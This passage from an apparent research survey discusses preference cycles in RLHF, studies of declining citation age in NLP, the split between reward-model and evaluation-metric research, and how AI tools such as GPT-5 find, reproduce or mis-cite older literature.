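The two measures conflict because win probabilities level off near 100% while scores keep rising. The difference in score can be much larger than in this example. If the fair response scored 1.2 and the good one 10, the gamble would average 3.33 and still lose to the fair response 51% of the time. A KL penalty can create the same conflict by penalizing some mixtures of responses much less than others.

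Which policy is better depends on what the scores mean. If they measure benefit to the user, the gamble may be worth taking, but in the Bradley–Terry model they only determine the odds of winning a vote. Zhang and colleagues' model can represent cycles, but their training method maximizes average log odds, so it would still choose the gamble here, whereas Nash learning would choose the fair response.

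### Whether cycles are common enough to matter

One objection is that most apparent cycles are noise. If three responses are equally good and one person votes on each pair at random, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. Munos and colleagues' results probably include an example. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the RLHF policy beat the self-play policy, the self-play policy beat a policy averaged over training, and the averaged policy beat the RLHF policy. Each preference was only about 51%, so the cycle could easily be due to chance.

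Chawla and colleagues tested the noise explanation on choices by seven open-weight language models. Each model compared every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers asked each question with four wordings and with the items in both orders. If choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

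In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The rule can also fail without a cycle like this one. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, the order is clear but the rule is still broken.

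The researchers then fitted mixtures of several Bradley–Terry rankings. These mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, but eight of the 28 combinations of model and task effectively needed only one ranking. Some models needed three or more rankings even for city populations, which have right answers, so multiple rankings can reflect systematic mistakes as well as conflicting values.

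The same analysis of human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas found the equivalent of 2.6 rankings. This is evidence that people really disagree, but they may disagree more about moral dilemmas than about summaries or coding answers. A direct test for RLHF would collect repeated human votes on all three pairs of the same three responses. Reliably telling a 60% preference from an even split takes about 200 votes per pair, and preference datasets often have only one.

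## Why research communities forget, and what it costs

Most of the older results in this history were published decades before language-model researchers needed them, so access was rarely the obstacle. As a broader explanation, people who study citations have proposed that researchers in fast-moving parts of AI cite old work less than they used to.

### How old the cited work is

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) collected the reference lists of 71,568 papers in natural language processing. They counted a reference as old if it was at least ten years older than the paper citing it. The share of old references rose to about 30% by 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021, while the average reference list grew by 42%. At those rates, a paper with 20 references in 2014 would have had six old ones, and a paper with 28 references in 2021 would have had about five. The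 share therefore fell mostly because papers added recent references, and only slightly because they dropped old ones.

Singh and colleagues define "citational amnesia" as a failure to cite enough relevant, good work from the past. They concede that nobody can measure this directly, because it takes an expert to judge which work is relevant and good, and how much of it is enough to cite.

Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* whether the trend was limited to language research, using about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 subject areas. In four areas of AI, the average age of references fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. The average barely changed in the rest of computer science, and it rose from 10.3 to 13.7 years in one branch of high-energy physics.

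The starting figure for AI is probably too high. It depends heavily on arXiv's general AI category, where the average age of references was 17.6 years in 2013 and 12.2 a year later. That category received 1,383 papers in 2013 and 663 in 2014, probably because the organizers of the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference uploaded its old proceedings in early 2013. If a 1990 paper is counted as a 2013 paper, its references all look 23 years older than they were. Without this category, the average for AI fell from about 10.5 years to 6.6, which is still a large change.

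Nguyen and Eger doubt that this is forgetting. Submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so authors had far more recent work to cite. Over the same period, the average age of a reference fell from 10.9 years to 6.2. A rough model can estimate how much of that fall growth could explain. Suppose NLP authors always picked references at random from everything in their field, and the field's output had been growing steadily until 2013. If yearly output then rose fivefold by 2022, like the conference submissions, the average age would fall from 10.9 years to 8.7. If output rose 33-fold, like the number of NLP papers on arXiv, the average would fall to 4.4. Growth could therefore explain a little under half of the actual fall or all of it, and the truth is probably in between, since some of arXiv's growth came from authors who had previously published elsewhere.

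Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, reject growth in the number of papers as the explanation for the decline in citations to older work. They sampled papers in 20 fields from a database of about 240 million, covering 1980 to 2023. Citations to older work had fallen from earlier peaks by 12.8% in NLP, 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% in the average field. After they adjusted for the number of papers, NLP's decline was still 10.4%.

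The adjustment does not resolve the objection, however. Wahle and colleagues divide the average reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers that year, so growth alone would look like forgetting. If a field grew from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while its references stayed ten years old on average, the adjusted figure would fall by 25%. Their correlations are better evidence, because they show that growth does not always make references younger. In computer science, output and reference age rose together from 2000 to 2010 but moved in opposite directions from 2010 to 2020. Alex Verstak and colleagues, who noticed the earlier rise in reference age, credited it to the web, which made old papers easier to find.

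More recent studies have not settled the cause. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined data through 2022 on 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers cite newer work than unfunded papers do.

These averages can't show whether authors missed a source they needed. Adding Bradley and Terry's 1952 article to a 2022 paper whose 50 references average six years old would raise the average to 7.3 years. The DPO paper cites that article but omits the control theory that already contained its formula for the reward. The averages also obscure differences between subjects. Wahle and colleagues found that NLP papers cite mathematics and linguistics from about 13 years back, and engineering from only four.

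### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Reward modelers also overlooked a neighboring field that was recent and well known. Researchers in translation and summarization build evaluation metrics, which are programs that score generated text. Like a reward model's score, a metric's score should agree with human judgment. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the two fields have developed separately, use different terms for the same methods, and repeat each other's mistakes. For example, researchers had found by 2019 that length distorts comparisons between summarization systems, and four years later others reported that language-model judges favor long answers.

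To measure the separation, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers a year from each field for 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations were to the other field, while almost 40% of citations in reward-modeling papers were to work on rewards or reinforcement learning. A keyword search misses some links. For example, the paper that introduced BLEU, the best-known translation metric, doesn't contain the word "metric" in its title or abstract. But there is a similar split in where the cited works were published, with reward-modeling papers mostly citing machine-learning conferences and metrics papers citing a wider range of venues.

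Reward-modeling papers from 2025 cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for metrics papers. A low figure is unsurprising in a field that began using language models only around 2019.

Gehrmann also looked for a case where the separation had affected a conclusion. Researchers who built a multilingual benchmark for reward models had found that large models struggled to choose between two translations of similar quality, and had concluded that such cases called for "more sophisticated mechanisms". They had not tried a translation metric, so Gehrmann compared one from 2022, the 550-million-parameter CometKiwi, with the two best large models.

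| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi did about as well as the better large model on translations into German and better than both large models on translations into Chinese. It did worse on translations into English, so its overall average is 68%, compared with about 72% for each of the others. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 pairs in each direction. If so, the lead in Chinese could be due to chance. The result still shows that the benchmark left out a baseline that a translation researcher would have thought of first.

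In another test, a model had to decide whether a news article supported the claims in a summary. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, while the best prompted language model reached 0.50. The metric had the advantage of training on judgments from the same dataset.

Gehrmann nevertheless opposes merging the fields. If developers train a model on the measure used to evaluate it, a high score may show only that the model has learned to satisfy that measure.

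### The argument that forgetting was costly

To show that forgetting an older result was costly, one has to establish four things:

1. The result was available when the newer researchers needed it.
2. It applied to language models.
3. The newer researchers did not use it.
4. Using it would have saved them effort or error.

The table applies these tests to one older result for each method in this history.

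| Method | Older result | Available? | Applicable? | Unused? | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | Scoring each item once per query, 2006 | Yes | Yes | InstructGPT's team apparently found it independently | Some failed training runs |
| Ties | Rao and Kupper's model, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Largely, until 2024 | Better-calibrated scores, but no better translations |
| Whole rankings | LambdaRank's weights, 2006 | Yes | Yes, with several scored responses per prompt | Until 2024 | About three points in win rate on dialogues |
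| KL penalty | Values of unfinished responses, 2006 | Yes | In theory | Yes, in early RLHF | Unknown |
| DPO | Formula for the best policy, 2006 | Yes | Yes | No, Ziegler and colleagues had it in 2019 | None |
| Model ratings | Joint fit to all results, 1929 | Yes | Yes | By Chatbot Arena, April to December 2023 | Repeated shuffling and misleading confidence intervals |
| Cyclic preferences | Maximal lotteries, 1965 | Yes | If people's preferences form cycles | Munos and colleagues apparently derived it again | A short derivation |

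Anyone with a good library could have read all seven results, but it is less certain that they applied. For example, the values of unfinished responses are hard to estimate at small β, and maximal lotteries matter only if preference cycles are common.

DPO does not meet the test of non-use because researchers had not forgotten the formula for the best policy, although Dvijotham and Todorov's work might have suggested solving that formula for the reward.

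The benefit of remembering older techniques is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Where there are measurements, the losses from forgetting look small or short-lived. LiPO tried LambdaRank's weights about eight months after DPO appeared, and Chatbot Arena's ranking hardly changed when its operators switched to fitting all the ratings jointly.

Neglecting ties may have done more harm than the translation experiments suggest. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on questions that can have several acceptable answers, and found them oversensitive, meaning that they gave equally good answers different scores. A policy trained on such scores would learn to prefer one good answer to another without reason. Grouping similar scores after training reduced the problem. It is still unclear whether training the reward models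 on ties would have prevented it.

### The case that it cost little

The opposing view is that older researchers could not have built a useful reward model, because they lacked language models that could process the text of an answer and companies willing to pay for tens of thousands of comparisons. RankNet, for example, worked from numerical features. By 2016, translation researchers were already using reinforcement learning, with word-overlap metrics such as BLEU as the reward. Gehrmann recounts that this could produce disfluent text with high scores. These researchers had a suitable algorithm, REINFORCE, but they lacked a good reward to maximize and would not have found one in older papers.

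Deriving a formula again can also be much faster than finding out whether someone has already done so. The equation that gives each rater a slope appeared in 2019, 2025 and 2026, and a competent statistician could write it down in an afternoon. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to work on mathematical problems that a public database listed as open. The longest and hardest step was checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question.

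A technique can also have benefits in a new setting that went unnoticed in the old one. RankNet's developers grouped the pairs for each query to save time, and InstructGPT's developers found that grouping also prevented overfitting. Old advice can even mislead. Anyone who followed the standard practice of deep reinforcement learning would have kept PPO's safeguards, which Ahmadian and colleagues found unnecessary for language models. Wahle and colleagues grant that forgetting some old work makes room for new ideas.

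This argument is convincing for formulas but weaker for warnings. Researchers who need an equation know that they need it. But nothing in a training run shows that keeping only the best and worst responses stretches the reward scale, so a team that has never read about the problem has no reason to look for it. Such an error can go unnoticed for years. That may be one reason so little harm from forgetting has been measured, and it makes the lack of measurements poor evidence that forgetting was harmless.

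### What carries memory and what blocks it

Textbooks passed some of the older knowledge on to later researchers. Stiennon and colleagues cited one for learning to rank, and the paper that introduced ListMLE cited one for the Plackett–Luce model. A textbook collects results under one title, so researchers can still find them after newer papers stop citing the original work.

Surveys serve a similar purpose in younger fields. Lambert and colleagues traced the ideas behind RLHF back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, through Bentham's utilitarianism and Bellman's work on control. They also noticed that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, although learning a reward from behavior is closely related to learning one from comparisons. They attributed this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. On this account, researchers cited the work they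 had built on, which did not include inverse reinforcement learning.

People who change fields may be the most effective at bringing techniques with them. Xuanhui Wang worked on LambdaLoss for search and then on LiPO for language models, and Joachims went from search clicks to models of cyclic matchups. Citations also tend to follow personal connections. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a coauthorship network of 2.1 million researchers and used it to trace the citations in 1,746 NLP papers from 2025. Between 7% and 10% of the citations were to the citing authors' own work or that of a direct coauthor, and the rate was highest when the cited work supported the citing authors' claims. These rates are approximate because the network could connect the citing and cited authors for only about a quarter of the citations. A team with no collaborators in control theory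 lacks this route to that field's results.

Older work is hard to find mainly because fields use different names for the same idea. Control theorists call the reference model "passive dynamics", statisticians call splitting a ranking into pairs "rank breaking", and economists call one form of the Plackett–Luce model the "rank-ordered logit". A search for any of the newer terms would miss much of the older work.

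Researchers also miss older work because it appeared in other fields' journals. Rao and Kupper published in a statistics journal and Kappen in a physics journal, and few machine-learning researchers browse either.

### Searching the literature with AI

AI search tools can find results written in unfamiliar vocabulary, because a researcher can state the result instead of guessing its author's wording. The best evidence comes from mathematics. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the problems that the site listed as open.

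*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how hard some published solutions to Erdős problems were to find. One solution followed from a 1984 paper that addressed a more general question in different terms and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. Another was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the comment, then translated and explained the German proofs.

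In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran their agent on the 700 problems that Bloom's site still listed as open. It correctly answered 13 of them as Erdős had intended them, but eight of those answers were already in the literature. The agent itself identified five of the published solutions. It produced its own solutions to the other three problems, and people later found earlier ones. Feng and colleagues could not rule out that the agent had learned those earlier solutions in training and reproduced them without attribution, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

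A language model can reproduce an old result without citing it. GPT-5 gave two computer scientists a proof about error-correcting codes that they thought was new. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had not named a source, but GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper when they asked in a new session.

Overlaps of this kind are common. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a public register of AI work on Erdős problems lists around 80 literature searches and about 25 cases in which AI solved a problem largely on its own and comparable earlier work turned up afterward. The choice of problems partly explains this. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the problems that AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them, although others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were not.

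Models that cite from memory, without searching, favor famous papers. Liu and colleagues removed the sentences containing citations from NLP papers and asked six models to fill the gaps. When supporting a claim, the models chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones originally cited. They also cited the authors' own circle much less often than the authors did, at most 1.6% of the time. This could help knowledge spread between fields, but only if it is already well known.

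It is less clear whether models prefer recent work. Liu and colleagues found that when models disagreed with a source, they cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than its authors did. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Andres Algaba and colleagues in which models favored recent papers. In both sets of experiments, models favored highly cited work.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a larger gap in citation counts. The genuine references that ten models supplied had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. But human authors also prefer well-known papers, so Liu and colleagues' comparison with the authors' own choices is fairer.

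AI-written reference entries also contain more errors when the cited paper is little known. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the details were correct in entries for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

A search system does not have to favor highly cited or recent papers. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) gave such papers extra weight in a system that matches texts by meaning, and this generally made the system worse at finding the works that review papers had cited.

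A language model writing about reward modeling from memory would probably cite Bradley and Terry, who are easy to find anyway, and miss the 2019 paper with the slope equation. Giving the equation to a search agent is more promising, since a similar approach worked for the Erdős problems. But the mathematicians knew their questions were old, while a team that has just derived a loss function may have no reason to think anyone has used it before.
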